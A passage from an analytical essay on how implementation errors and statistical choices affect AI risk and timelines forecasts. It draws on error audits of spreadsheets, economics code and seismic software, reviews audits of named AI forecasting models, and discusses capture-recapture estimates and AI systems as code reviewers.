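Murray and colleagues "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making" and present the results as a starting point for criticism. They think the models can still help with relative judgements, such as which risks to tackle first. I would be cautious about those too, because the narrowing of intervals affected some scenarios more than others and could change their ranking.

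### Means, medians and rare large values

Products of uncertain quantities often have a long upper tail. If the factors are lognormal, their product is too, and its log standard deviation σ follows from adding the squares of the factors' own. Four independent factors with log standard deviations of 0.75, each with an 80% interval that spans about a factor of seven, give a product with σ = 1.5. For any lognormal,

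mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2).

With σ = 1.5, the mean is 3.1 times the median. About 77% of the runs fall below the mean, and the highest 7% account for half of it. Two people using the same correct simulation could report figures that differ threefold because one gives the mean and the other the median. If the four factors were perfectly correlated, σ would be 3 and the mean would be 90 times the median.

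Rare large values also make the mean converge slowly. With N runs, its standard error as a share of the mean is √((e^(σ²) − 1) ÷ N).

| σ | Mean ÷ median | Error of the median, 10,000 runs | Error of the mean, 10,000 runs | Runs for a 1% error in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 2,800 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 85,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.5% | 7.3% | 540,000 |
| 3 | 90 | 3.8% | 90% | 81 million |

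At σ = 3, half of the mean comes from about 13 of the 10,000 runs. Most simulations will include too few of these runs, so their mean will be too low. The estimated standard error will also be too low, because it is calculated from the same runs. When the factors are independent, multiplying their means avoids the problem.

SaferAI's PERT distributions have an upper limit, so its means converge faster. But a PERT distribution can't match an 80% interval whose top is more than about 18 times its bottom, while the 80% interval of a lognormal with σ = 1.5 spans a factor of 47. If an expert gave an interval that wide, the fitted curve would be too narrow. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail and that their method therefore likely understates the total risk. They suggest modelling extreme events separately.

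Their results also describe uncertainty about average annual damage, not about the damage in a particular year. Suppose everyone agrees that an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding each year and would cost $10 million. Every run of the model then gives $1 million, so the results show no uncertainty, although the real loss will be either zero or $10 million. The methodology paper's abstract gives "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages" as a claim such models support. Calculating that probability requires a second layer of simulation that randomly draws the events, which the paper mentions as a possible extension.

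### Tests for multiplied factors

Most of these tests need only a few extra runs, and several need no simulation at all.

| Test | What a correct model should give | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Set one required factor to 0, then to 1 | Zero, then the product of the other factors | A wrong formula or a factor the code ignores |
| For each expert, multiply the means of the factors, then average over experts | The simulated mean, within sampling error, if each expert's factors are independent | A fault in the sampling, or too few runs |
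| Split one factor into two parts with the same product | No change | Separate draws from a pool of experts |
| Shuffle the answers between experts | A different mean if their answers are correlated | If nothing changes, the program may already be mixing experts |
| Enter the baseline estimates as the estimates with AI | No increase in risk | Narrower intervals or a changed baseline |
| Raise the AI's capability | No fall in risk, unless the expert can explain it | Careless or inconsistent estimates |
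| Compare the fitted intervals with the experts' own | A close match | A distribution that can't take the required shape |
| Leave out one expert at a time | A modest change in the mean | A headline number that depends on one person |
| Repeat with new random seeds | Nearly the same mean and median | A mean that rests on a few extreme runs |

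## How often implementation errors change headline numbers

Nobody has counted how many AI risk models contain implementation errors, or how many of those errors changed a headline number. The errors in the AI 2027 model, METR's fit and the Chinchilla law can't be used to estimate a rate, because those models aren't a random sample. Researchers have counted errors more systematically in spreadsheets, economics papers and seismic software. Errors are common in all three, but it is much less clear how often they change a conclusion.

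### Spreadsheets

Many business spreadsheets resemble AI risk models in that a subject expert writes them, often alone, and formal testing is rare. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) pools audits of 85 working spreadsheets. Inspectors examined each one for several days and found errors in 94% of them. The paper also pools 14 laboratory experiments in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of their cells contained errors.

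The 94% mixes errors of very different sizes. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, gives the thresholds that several audits used:

| Audit | Spreadsheets | What counted as an error | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1992 | 273 | Large enough to require more tax | 11% |
| Davies and Ikin, 1987 | 19 | "Serious" | 21% |
| KPMG, 1997 | 22 | "Major" | 91% |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | Result off by at least 5% | 91% |

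Panko thinks most of the older audits used methods unlikely to catch the majority of errors. The tax audit also left out any mistake that made the taxpayer overpay. Even so, a range of 11% to 91% is too wide for a forecaster to estimate how often an error matters.

*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) gives a lower figure, saying that many field audits found "show stopper" errors in only about 5% of spreadsheets. I would treat the 5% as an informed guess, because *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) traces it to interviews with two professional auditors and says that hard data are lacking.

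Error rates per formula allow a rough calculation for programs. If a proportion p of formulas are wrong, *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives the chance that a spreadsheet with n different formulas contains at least one error as

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

According to Panko, 0.1% to 0.3% of lines in professional software still contain errors after several stages of testing. At those rates, a program of 300 lines, about the length of the AI 2027 model, would have a 26% to 59% chance of containing at least one error. At an error rate of 2%, near the bottom of the range Panko gives for code under development, the chance is above 99%.

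The formula assumes that errors are independent, and it ignores their size. Many lines in a forecasting script only load files or draw graphs. The rate also depends on how people count errors. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes an audit of 50 spreadsheets in which each mistake affected ten cells on average, so counting affected cells would give a rate ten times too high.

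Authors are poor judges of whether their own work is correct. In one experiment that Panko cites, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of participants had made one. The participants were students, but other studies have also found overconfidence among experts.

### Economics papers

A forecasting script is closer to the code behind an economics paper than to a company's accounts. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 articles from 12 leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. Teams of researchers spent an average of 13 working days rerunning the code, looking for mistakes and trying other reasonable analyses. They reproduced more than 85% of the published claims but found coding errors in about 25% of the studies.

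Rerunning a program repeats its mistakes, so a paper's results can be reproducible and still be wrong. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), an earlier version of the same project, gives the example of a dataset with many duplicated observations. It reports errors in 26 of the 110 studies, most often in the control variables (10 studies) or the sample (8). The true share is probably higher, because the teams may have missed some errors and many authors had not shared their raw data or the code that cleaned it.

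Neither version counts how many conclusions the errors changed. The closest evidence comes from 23 cases in which a team recoded the analysis, usually in different software. Ten recodings produced minor differences and three produced major ones, which Brodeur and colleagues define as affecting at least one of the original paper's claims. The rate of major differences was therefore 13%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 34%. Some differences may come from the software rather than the original authors' mistakes.

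When one team used a newer version of the statistical program R, which generates random numbers differently, about half of the main claims no longer held. A Monte Carlo forecast that changed this much would need more runs.

Modelling choices often mattered even when the code was correct. When the teams changed the analysis in reasonable ways, 28% of the statistically significant estimates lost significance or changed direction.

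People can attribute a large correction to a coding mistake that caused only part of it, as happened with the best-known spreadsheet error in economics. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP shrank by 0.1% a year on average. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained their spreadsheet, reanalysed the data with Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, and found average growth of 2.2%. One formula had left out five of the 20 countries, but this accounted for only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points. Most of the rest came from omitted years and from the way Reinhart and Rogoff weighted countries. Similarly, the bug in AI 2027 caused a third of the total shift when the forecast was corrected.

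### Independently written seismic software

*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, the main tool in the search for oil and gas. Competing companies had written the packages independently, but 14 of the processing steps followed the same published mathematics. Hatton supplied the same data for all nine, along with a 46-page document that fixed the order of the steps and every parameter value.

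The packages agreed to six significant figures at the start of the calculation and to only one at the end. Some also shifted the data by one or two time steps, an off-by-one error that Hatton allowed for before comparing the results. All the companies had quality systems and written testing policies, but comparing the packages exposed errors that their own tests had missed.

*How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) includes an abstract reporting that disagreement grows by about 1% per 4,000 lines of code. At that rate, a 300-line model would be off by less than 0.1%. I wouldn't rely on that extrapolation, because one wrong formula can change a short program's result by any amount. The abstract also reports that the disagreement was not random, so averaging several forecasts would not necessarily remove it.

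### Which AI models outsiders have checked

Calculating an error rate for AI risk models would require a list of models to use as the denominator. The table covers nine models whose code, inputs or interactive versions are at least partly public. An entry of "None known" may only mean that nobody has published an audit.

| Model | Outside scrutiny of the calculation | Checks its authors report | Confirmed implementation error |
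|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) | None known | Alternative inputs | None known |
| Froolow's survey model (2022) | Commenters examined the averages and separate draws | Merged steps, small changes to Carlsmith's inputs | None known |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | A reader traced an odd result through the code | Sensitivity analysis | None known |
| METR's time horizons (2025) | Several reanalyses | Bootstrap, later cross-validation and added noise | Penalty on the slope |
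| AI 2027 timelines model (2025) | titotal and Johnson | Backcast, after the critique | Interpolation of speed-ups |
| Epoch AI's GATE, a model of AI and the economy (2025) | None known | Alternative inputs | None known |
| SaferAI's cyber-risk models (2025) | None known | Reviews of the estimates | None known |
| AI Futures Model (2025) | None known | General testing, without details in the announcement | Unclear |
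| Moss's time-horizon forecasts (2026) | METR researchers questioned the 80% horizons | Cross-validation | None known |

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project corrected two figures and their descriptions, and wrote that the correction moved the forecasts slightly. The entry for the AI Futures Model is unclear because the project did not explain whether the fault was in the model or only in the figures.

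None of the nine papers reports simulation-based calibration (SBC), but this is a gap only for Moss's model, the only Bayesian fit among them. More of the papers could have used tests with known exact answers, backcasts or a second implementation, but few report any of these checks.

Outsiders have examined five of the models closely, and two had a confirmed implementation error. If the five were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of models with such an error would run from 5% to 85%. They are not a random sample, so the uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests.

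### Why known errors are a biased sample

Famous models attract more readers, some of whom check the code, but errors in these models aren't always corrected early. The Chinchilla law went uncorrected for two years.

Auditors are also drawn to striking results, which errors can produce, so their findings can overstate how common errors are. Suppose 20 out of 100 models contain a serious error. Of these 20, 40% give a striking result, compared with 10% of the 80 sound models. There are then 16 striking results, half of them from faulty models. Someone who audited only those 16 models would estimate the error rate at 50%, when it is 20% across all 100.

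Debugging before publication creates a different bias, because authors are more likely to catch errors that produce surprising results. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* reports an experiment in which candidates for research jobs were about 20% more likely to detect a simple coding error when it led to an unexpected result. If authors catch 60% of the errors that move a result away from what they expect and 50% of those that move it closer, and both kinds are equally common at first, 56% of the surviving errors will favour the expected answer. This bias is modest after one round of checking, but it grows if reviewers with the same expectations check the code again.

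These biases work in different directions, and I don't know which is larger. I guess that between a tenth and a third of unaudited AI risk models contain an implementation error that noticeably changes the headline number. The lower end is close to the share of major differences in the economics recodings. The upper end allows for these models getting less testing than leading economics journals require. Someone who gave more weight to the spreadsheet audits would choose a higher range.

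### Estimating the errors that nobody has found

Two reviewers who check the same model independently can estimate how many errors both have missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark some animals, release them and see how many turn up in a later catch. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, and m of these are the same, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

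Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, a second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, there are 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different errors, so about 4 remain unfound.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently, agree on what counts as an error and have the same chance of finding each one. Real errors vary a lot in how hard they are to find. Panko reports that people find about 60% of spreadsheet errors on average, but in one study of 14 errors, fewer than 10% of participants found each of the three hardest.

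The estimate is too low when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a model has 10 easy errors, which each of two reviewers finds 90% of the time, and 10 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds 10 errors on average, with about 8.2 in common. The formula gives a total of about 12, so the reviewers will think they have found nearly everything, although about 8 errors remain. If the reviewers specialise, with one checking the code and the other the inputs, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate is too high.

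A model of 300 lines may contain only one or two errors, which is too few for this method. If the lists don't overlap at all, the formula divides by zero. Planting known errors works better. If a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted errors and 3 real ones, a rough estimate is that the model had 5 real errors and 2 remain. The planted errors need to be about as hard to find as the real ones, and someone has to remove them afterward.

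### AI systems as code reviewers

AI systems could make it practical to review every published forecast this way, but there is little direct evidence of how well they review research code, and some of it is out of date. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (2025), Abel Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked published social science papers. Teams without AI found on average 0.7 more major errors than teams with AI assistance, and 1.1 more than teams that left most of the work to the AI. The teams used 2024 versions of ChatGPT, which are far weaker than current systems.

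SciCoQA, a benchmark released in January 2026, tests whether language models can find places where a paper's description doesn't match its code, which is closer to the problem of checking a forecast. The best model in the original tests found fewer than half of the real mismatches. Newer models would probably do better, but I know of no comparable test on AI timelines or risk models.

Some AI researchers already rely on this kind of review. In a METR note on how much coding agents increase the output of Anthropic's researchers, Kwa (2026) discloses that Claude checked the maths but no second person did. The disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust the check. They could judge it better if they also knew how often Claude catches errors planted in similar calculations. If Claude found nine out of ten, a clean review would be decent evidence that the maths is correct.

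Running the same AI system twice doesn't provide two independent reviewers, since both runs will tend to miss the same errors. Capture-recapture would then underestimate how many errors remain. An AI reviewer also can't know what the author intended if the write-up is too vague, as with the AI 2027 speed-up formula.

### Bugs compared with ordinary revisions

Forecasters regularly change their dates for reasons unrelated to bugs. The AI Futures Project's revisions show how large these changes can be. The milestones differ slightly between revisions, so the shifts can't be added together.

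| Date | Revision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in the AI 2027 model | New modelling of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moves from late 2029 to mid 2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030 | Faster growth in time horizons and impressive new coding agents |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New evidence and forecasting methods |
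| November 2026 | An AI that can replace human AI researchers becomes likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing |

For the December 2025 revision, the AI Futures Project compared the two models with Lifland's median inputs. The AI 2027 model put a superhuman coder in January 2027 with accelerating time horizons, and the new model put it in December 2031. It divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

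| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates of other parameters | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as a separate input | 1 year |

The first row includes the effect of the interpolation bug. The old model gave AI much larger speed-ups partway to the superhuman coder, and about half of that difference came from the bug and the rest from a deliberate choice of formula. The row also includes the old model's failure to account properly for diminishing returns to research, which its authors had not realised they were assuming away. The bug therefore probably accounts for less than one of the five years, which is consistent with the nine-month effect of correcting it alone.

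In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), most of the changes were to inputs. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one. Their medians moved about a year and a half earlier. That shift was roughly twice the effect of the AI 2027 bug and several times the effect of METR's penalty.

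By August, the forecasters were less willing to rely on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite horizon does. They added methods that extrapolate AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers. The results changed little, but a mistake in one method now affected the forecast less.

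The November revision responded to a surprisingly high estimate from METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's, had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

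This amounts to a predictive check on new data, and the model did badly. Lifland and colleagues considered whether wrong parameters or missing mechanisms explained the result, but reached no firm conclusion. An implementation error is another possible explanation, although nothing in the forecast points to a specific one. METR's estimate could also be wrong.

They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. The variety of methods supports this to some extent. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, so a bug in one of them would not change the overall picture much. But several methods depend on METR's estimate or on related reports of how much AI helps researchers, and an error there could change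 all of their results at once.

Lifland and colleagues kept only the AI Futures Model's simulated runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. If 4% of runs pass such a filter, the sampling error of the median is about five times larger than if all the runs were kept, other things being equal. Someone repeating the calculation should therefore report how many runs remain. The filtered forecast also relies on the most extreme runs of a model that had just failed to predict the data.

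Forecasters can allow for mistakes they haven't found. In December 2025 Lifland set his own median for full coding automation at mid 2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly because of unknown limitations and mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He made a smaller allowance for mistakes than he had with the AI 2027 model, reasoning that the AI Futures Project had tested the new one much better. Such an allowance is sensible, but both its direction and its size have to be guessed. By April 2026, new evidence had moved his median to mid 2030.

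### When a possible flaw outweighs the estimate

A shift of a few months rarely matters when a forecast's uncertainty spans many years. An error can matter far more when a model produces a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

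P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. That is a thousand times the report's estimate, so almost all of the reader's estimate of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

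Ord and colleagues consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of error reasonable for a single simple calculation. A risk model contains many calculations, so the chance that at least one is wrong is higher. They note that hospitals get drug doses wrong more often, 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and transcription errors.

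The same one in a thousand chance of a flaw hardly matters when the estimate is 10%. If the reader would put the risk at 20% on learning that the model was flawed, the overall probability rises only to 10.01%. For AI risk models, a higher chance of a flaw seems right, perhaps 20%, which is within my range for serious implementation errors. The next table shows how a 20% chance of a flaw changes a large estimate and a tiny one.

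| Model's estimate | Reader's estimate if the model is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% | 8.4% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 0.2% |

Allowing for a possible flaw moves the 10% estimate up or down by about two percentage points, and raises the tiny estimate 200-fold, because almost any other plausible value is higher. Carlsmith's original 5% belongs with the larger estimates. But multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps can easily give 0.001%, and anyone who gets that result should be much less confident in it than the arithmetic suggests.

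A second, independent calculation makes it less likely that an error goes unnoticed. If two implementations each have a 20% chance of a serious error and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. Shared assumptions make the real chance higher, as they do with human reviewers.

Checking the code also catches only some of the possible errors. Ord and colleagues divide the chance that an argument is sound into three factors: the background theory is adequate, the model is adequate given the theory, and the calculation is correct. If a forecaster gives these factors probabilities of 95%, 70% and 80%, the argument has a 53% chance of being sound. Perfect code would raise that only to about 67%, because the forecaster's largest doubt is whether the model describes AI well enough.
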